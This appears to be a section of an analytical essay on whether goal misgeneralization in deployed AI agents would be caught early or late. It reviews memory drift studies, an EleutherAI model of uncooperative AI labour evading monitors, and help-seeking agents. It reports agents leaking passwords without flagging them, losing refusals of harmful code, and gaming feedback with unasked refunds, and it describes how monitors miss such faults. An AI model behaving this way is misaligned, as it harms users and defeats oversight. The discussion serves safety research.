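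Martin considers two precedents for whether accidents would slow deployment. Governments have treated nuclear weapons with great caution, and it would be surprising if they kept deploying AI through a series of worsening disasters. But people went on burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change. He thinks which comparison fits better depends on how long the damage lags behind the profits and how much of it falls on other people. The glove case is mixed, since the damage comes late but falls on the hospitals, which can stop buying the product. After OpenAI released a sycophantic update, it withdrew the update within days and kept ChatGPT running. That was reasonable, but it suggests that when a fix is available, an accident can lead to a repair without slowing deployment.

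The other end of the U also depends on visible accidents. Even a proxy goal that nobody could remove might raise costs without anyone noticing.

Christiano adds in *What failure looks like* that people may not respond until they get a clear warning, and that if they stop small failures early, there may be no medium-sized ones to warn them. He was writing about influence-seeking systems, but the point also applies here. If the developer blocked each padding seller within a day, no hospital would lose more than a few thousand dollars, and nobody would ask what the system is really pursuing before hundreds of sellers started padding in the same week.

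Small failures are still worth fixing. If the developer responds to the first padded order by retraining the system to look at final prices, the warning is no longer needed. The danger comes from fixes that remove the symptom but leave the system's goal unchanged. Publishing a count of blocked sellers and cancelled orders would preserve much of the warning without the damage.

### Agents whose memories grow

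The argument so far assumes a fixed system in a changing market. But many AI agents now keep notes from one task to the next and read some of them before acting, so using an agent moves it away from the situations in its training even if the outside world stays the same. *Agent Drift* (2026) emphasizes that behaviour can change like this without any retraining, and that agents with a shared memory can reinforce one another's changes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several forms of drift. For example, repeated summarizing can distort what an agent knows, and biases that build up in its memory can lead it away from its original instructions.

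Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured such an effect in office assistants with eight types of memory. They counted a violation only if the same model behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. In simulated work for a medical practice and a university, the violation rate generally rose with the amount of stored history. It reached 30–50% for designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed at 10–20% for one that kept mainly recent material. Most of the rise remained when they shuffled the history, so the amount of material seems to matter more than its order.

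In another test, agents had access to a developer's files and passwords. As routine notes accumulated, the agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, and none of them ever flagged the problem.

Memory can also make a model refuse harmful requests less often. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent summarize its strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% when it could see the summaries. In another test, they gave leading models invented records of past successes and failures in areas such as sales and medicine. In more than 60% of cases, top models repeated what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. For instance, a customer-service agent may learn that refunds bring good ratings and start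 offering them unasked.

These results suggest why fixes might stop working. A developer tests a fix on an agent with one memory, but customers run thousands of copies whose memories increasingly differ. The fix may work on a fresh copy and fail on one with a year of notes. *DriftGuard* (2026) also points out that safety filters for prompts and answers largely miss faults that start in memory, where one bad note can keep re-entering otherwise harmless tasks.

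There are good objections to treating this as support for the late scenario. Most of the failures were leaks or errors of judgement, and the refund example involves flawed feedback, so few of them are clear cases of goal misgeneralization. Al-Tawaha and colleagues got their highest rates with requests chosen because they had already caused trouble in a pilot. The drift is also easier to control than a change in the economy, because a developer can shorten the agent's memory or run the agent without it. The researchers' monitor, which checked retrieved notes before the agent replied, caught 97% of violations in the medical test and 98% in the university one, but its overall scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false, so users might learn to ignore them.

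Some memory failures are much easier to notice. In *GLOVE* (2026), one agent's success rate in a simulated online shop fell from 85% to zero after the shop changed, because its memories no longer applied. This is capability misgeneralization, and a customer would notice it on the first day. Rechecking memories against the environment restored much of the lost performance in a similar test, but it would not help an agent whose memories were accurate and whose goal was wrong.

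### Can oversight keep up?

Overseers increasingly need AI to monitor other AI, so a fault in today's systems could make faults in the next ones harder to find. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of this problem. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative parts. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if thorough later audits would flag it and it tends to reproduce itself in successor systems.

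Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. The model's clock is the growth of AI labour, so a prime means the rate of change per 2.7-fold increase:

q′ = γ(U/F − q)

U = (1 − O)G

G = k_c(1 − q) + k_h h + k_u q

F = 1 − q + h + k_u q − δOG

U is new uncooperative labour and F is all new labour. The share q therefore moves towards U/F, at a speed that depends on how fast new systems replace old ones (γ). G is the uncooperative labour that would arise if nobody fixed anything. Cooperative AI (k_c) and humans (k_h) produce some of it by accident, and existing uncooperative labour produces the rest (k_u). Developers fix a fraction O of G. They destroy a share δ of what they fix, for instance by blocking an output, and turn the remainder into cooperative labour.

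The fraction O depends on known but unfixed problems b, fixed problems s, and ways of failing that escape the monitors, e:

b′ = M/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = E/F − e

M = c_m(1 − q + h/a_H)

E = c_0 F + a c_m q

O = s/(b + s + e)

Humans and cooperative AI find problems at a rate M, where a_H is how well AI does this work compared with humans, and developers fix the problems at a rate ρ. New blind spots arise at a rate E. Some arise because automation gets harder to monitor as it grows (c_0), and others because uncooperative systems try to evade the monitors (a). The final subtraction in each of the first three lines accounts for the growth of AI labour, which shrinks every stock in relative terms.

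In the central case, q starts at 5%, h is 5, both leakage rates are 0.062, k_u is 1 and O is about 0.28. This makes U/F about 5%, so q is nearly stable. If human labour becomes negligible and nothing else changes, U/F rises to 8%, because people's work no longer dilutes the self-reproducing part. Monitoring weakens as q grows, and q levels off at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk. Roughly tripling the monitoring or halving the assumed leakage would keep q below 10%.

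EleutherAI drew many sets of plausible parameters for the model and found that 35% of the resulting futures stayed below 10%. That share rises to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour equals human labour, and falls to 29% if it is higher. Visible misbehaviour is therefore a useful warning, but for every good future there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good one's. A sudden failure would be easier to see than a gradual one, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding.

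EleutherAI acknowledges that its inputs are uncertain. It estimated the starting share by taking an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% and guessing that monitors catch half. It also counted all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it were, the long-run share would be around 1.5%. The model holds the leakage and reproduction rates constant and becomes unreliable once the uncooperative share is large, so the 25% should be read as "too high" rather than as a forecast. For the fifth claim, the most important limitation is that developers in the model never increase their safety effort when they see trouble, so it can't predict whether real developers would.

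The model was built for deception and AI research, but setting deliberate evasion to zero adapts it to an open proxy goal. With the other central values unchanged, the long-run share falls only from 25% to about 18%. In this model, faults that nobody is hiding can still spread faster than oversight corrects them if they reproduce. A discount-seeking system's fault would reproduce if the system's purchases became training examples for its successor.

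### Retraining and rehearsal

Continual retraining is the simplest remedy for a proxy goal, and it might work even if nobody has identified the proxy. But the model learns from harm that has already happened. Retraining also requires that the model's behavior continue to be scored correctly, which is harder to ensure if other AI systems supply the scores.

Retraining can also damage other behaviour. Shao and colleagues tested models that improve by setting themselves coding problems and solving them. Over 200 steps of this self-training, the models gradually became less safe in their responses to a standard set of harmful requests. Retraining on accurately scored purchases is a different process and may not have the same effect, but the result is a reason to repeat the safety tests after each round.

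Developers could instead rehearse the change by training a system in a simulated economy full of AI. Minimax-regret training would help find situations that reveal the failure, if the simulator can produce them. In one respect an AI-heavy economy is easier to simulate than a human one, because developers can run copies of the software that will do the selling. They could reward the copies for profit and see whether any discover padding. But they can't run models that don't exist yet, so a rehearsal with today's sellers may miss what cleverer ones will try.

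### Agents that ask for help

A third approach is to have an agent ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun. Their main agent had trained with the coin at the far right. The mentor was another agent that had trained with the coin in random places, and it chose the main agent's next move whenever the main agent asked for help. The researchers used 1,000 levels with the coin moved to compare ways of deciding when to ask.

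In one set of methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure what to do, for example when even its preferred move had a low probability. This worked better than never asking, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin. The researchers then added a program that checks for unusual observations, using either the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it, and this did somewhat better. Asking at random times clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and roughly matched the best of the others, probably because random requests often came early in the level.

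Trinh and colleagues trained a program to decide when an agent should ask for help. To find out how much better the agent could do, they trained the program on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. When the program was given the screen, it asked for help 11.4% of the time if the coin was present and never if it was absent. A second version was given only the agent's internal representation. It asked more often when the coin was absent, and seemed to rely on ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers concluded that the agent probably did not represent the coin at all, and an agent that has learned to ignore an object can hardly recognize that the object is in an unusual place.

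In later work, the group found that a simple rule worked better than the sophisticated detectors. Under this rule, the agent asks for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. The rule suits a game in which a failing agent gets stuck at a wall. The glove buyer never gets stuck, because every padded order goes through promptly and shows an excellent discount, so it would have to ask for help with the orders it rates best.

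### When the damage can't be undone

Retraining after the harm, yearly audits and repeated small fixes work only if the loss can be reversed. The agent in Tree Gridworld recovered because trees occasionally grew back. These remedies can get back money from an overpriced contract, but they can't bring back a patient who died when the gloves ran out, and they may not bring back glove makers that closed years ago.

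In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score an agent by multiplying its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because it cannot recover from even one. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. They prove that, in general, an agent must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes.

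Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also do useful work. In their "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, an agent can't find out which is which without risking permanent low reward, but a mentor can show it. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor in the long run while asking for help less and less often.

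The long run may take a very large number of steps. The worst-case bound on the agent's total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on the average shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. The proof also assumes that the agent can judge how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, which the CoinRun agent failed to do. Finally, it assumes that a competent mentor is available, but in the late scenario the clerks who could have served as mentors have left.

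Remedies for irreversible harm must act beforehand to be useful, as rehearsal in simulation and asking before a decision do. Hospitals can also keep the damage reversible by retaining some clerks and keeping contracts with more than one glove maker. This protects them even if nobody has guessed the proxy, but it gives up part of the saving that made the system attractive.

### Signs of early or late discovery

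People can check most of the conditions for correction before anything has gone wrong.

| What to check | Favours early discovery | Favours late discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | People still make a random share of the decisions | Nearly every organization uses a similar system |
| Visibility | One user can recognize a bad decision | The harm shows only across thousands of cases |
| Small failures | Developers count them and look for a common cause | Staff fix each one and keep no record |
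| Memory | Developers test agents with months of accumulated notes | Developers test only fresh copies |
| Requests for help | The agent asks before it acts | The agent asks after failing, or never |
| Audits of old models | New methods find little that earlier ones missed | New methods keep finding more |
| Ability to stop | Staff have recently worked without the system | Nobody remembers how |

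EleutherAI compared successive Anthropic reports that rescored the same models with newer versions of an automated audit, and found that misbehaviour scores tended to rise. The newer audits also used different AI judges, which may simply have been stricter. But if the newer audits did uncover more, the earlier ones missed a good deal of misbehaviour in models that people were already using. EleutherAI recommends that developers preserve old models, the audits used on them and samples of the models' work, so that later researchers can measure how much each generation of audits missed.
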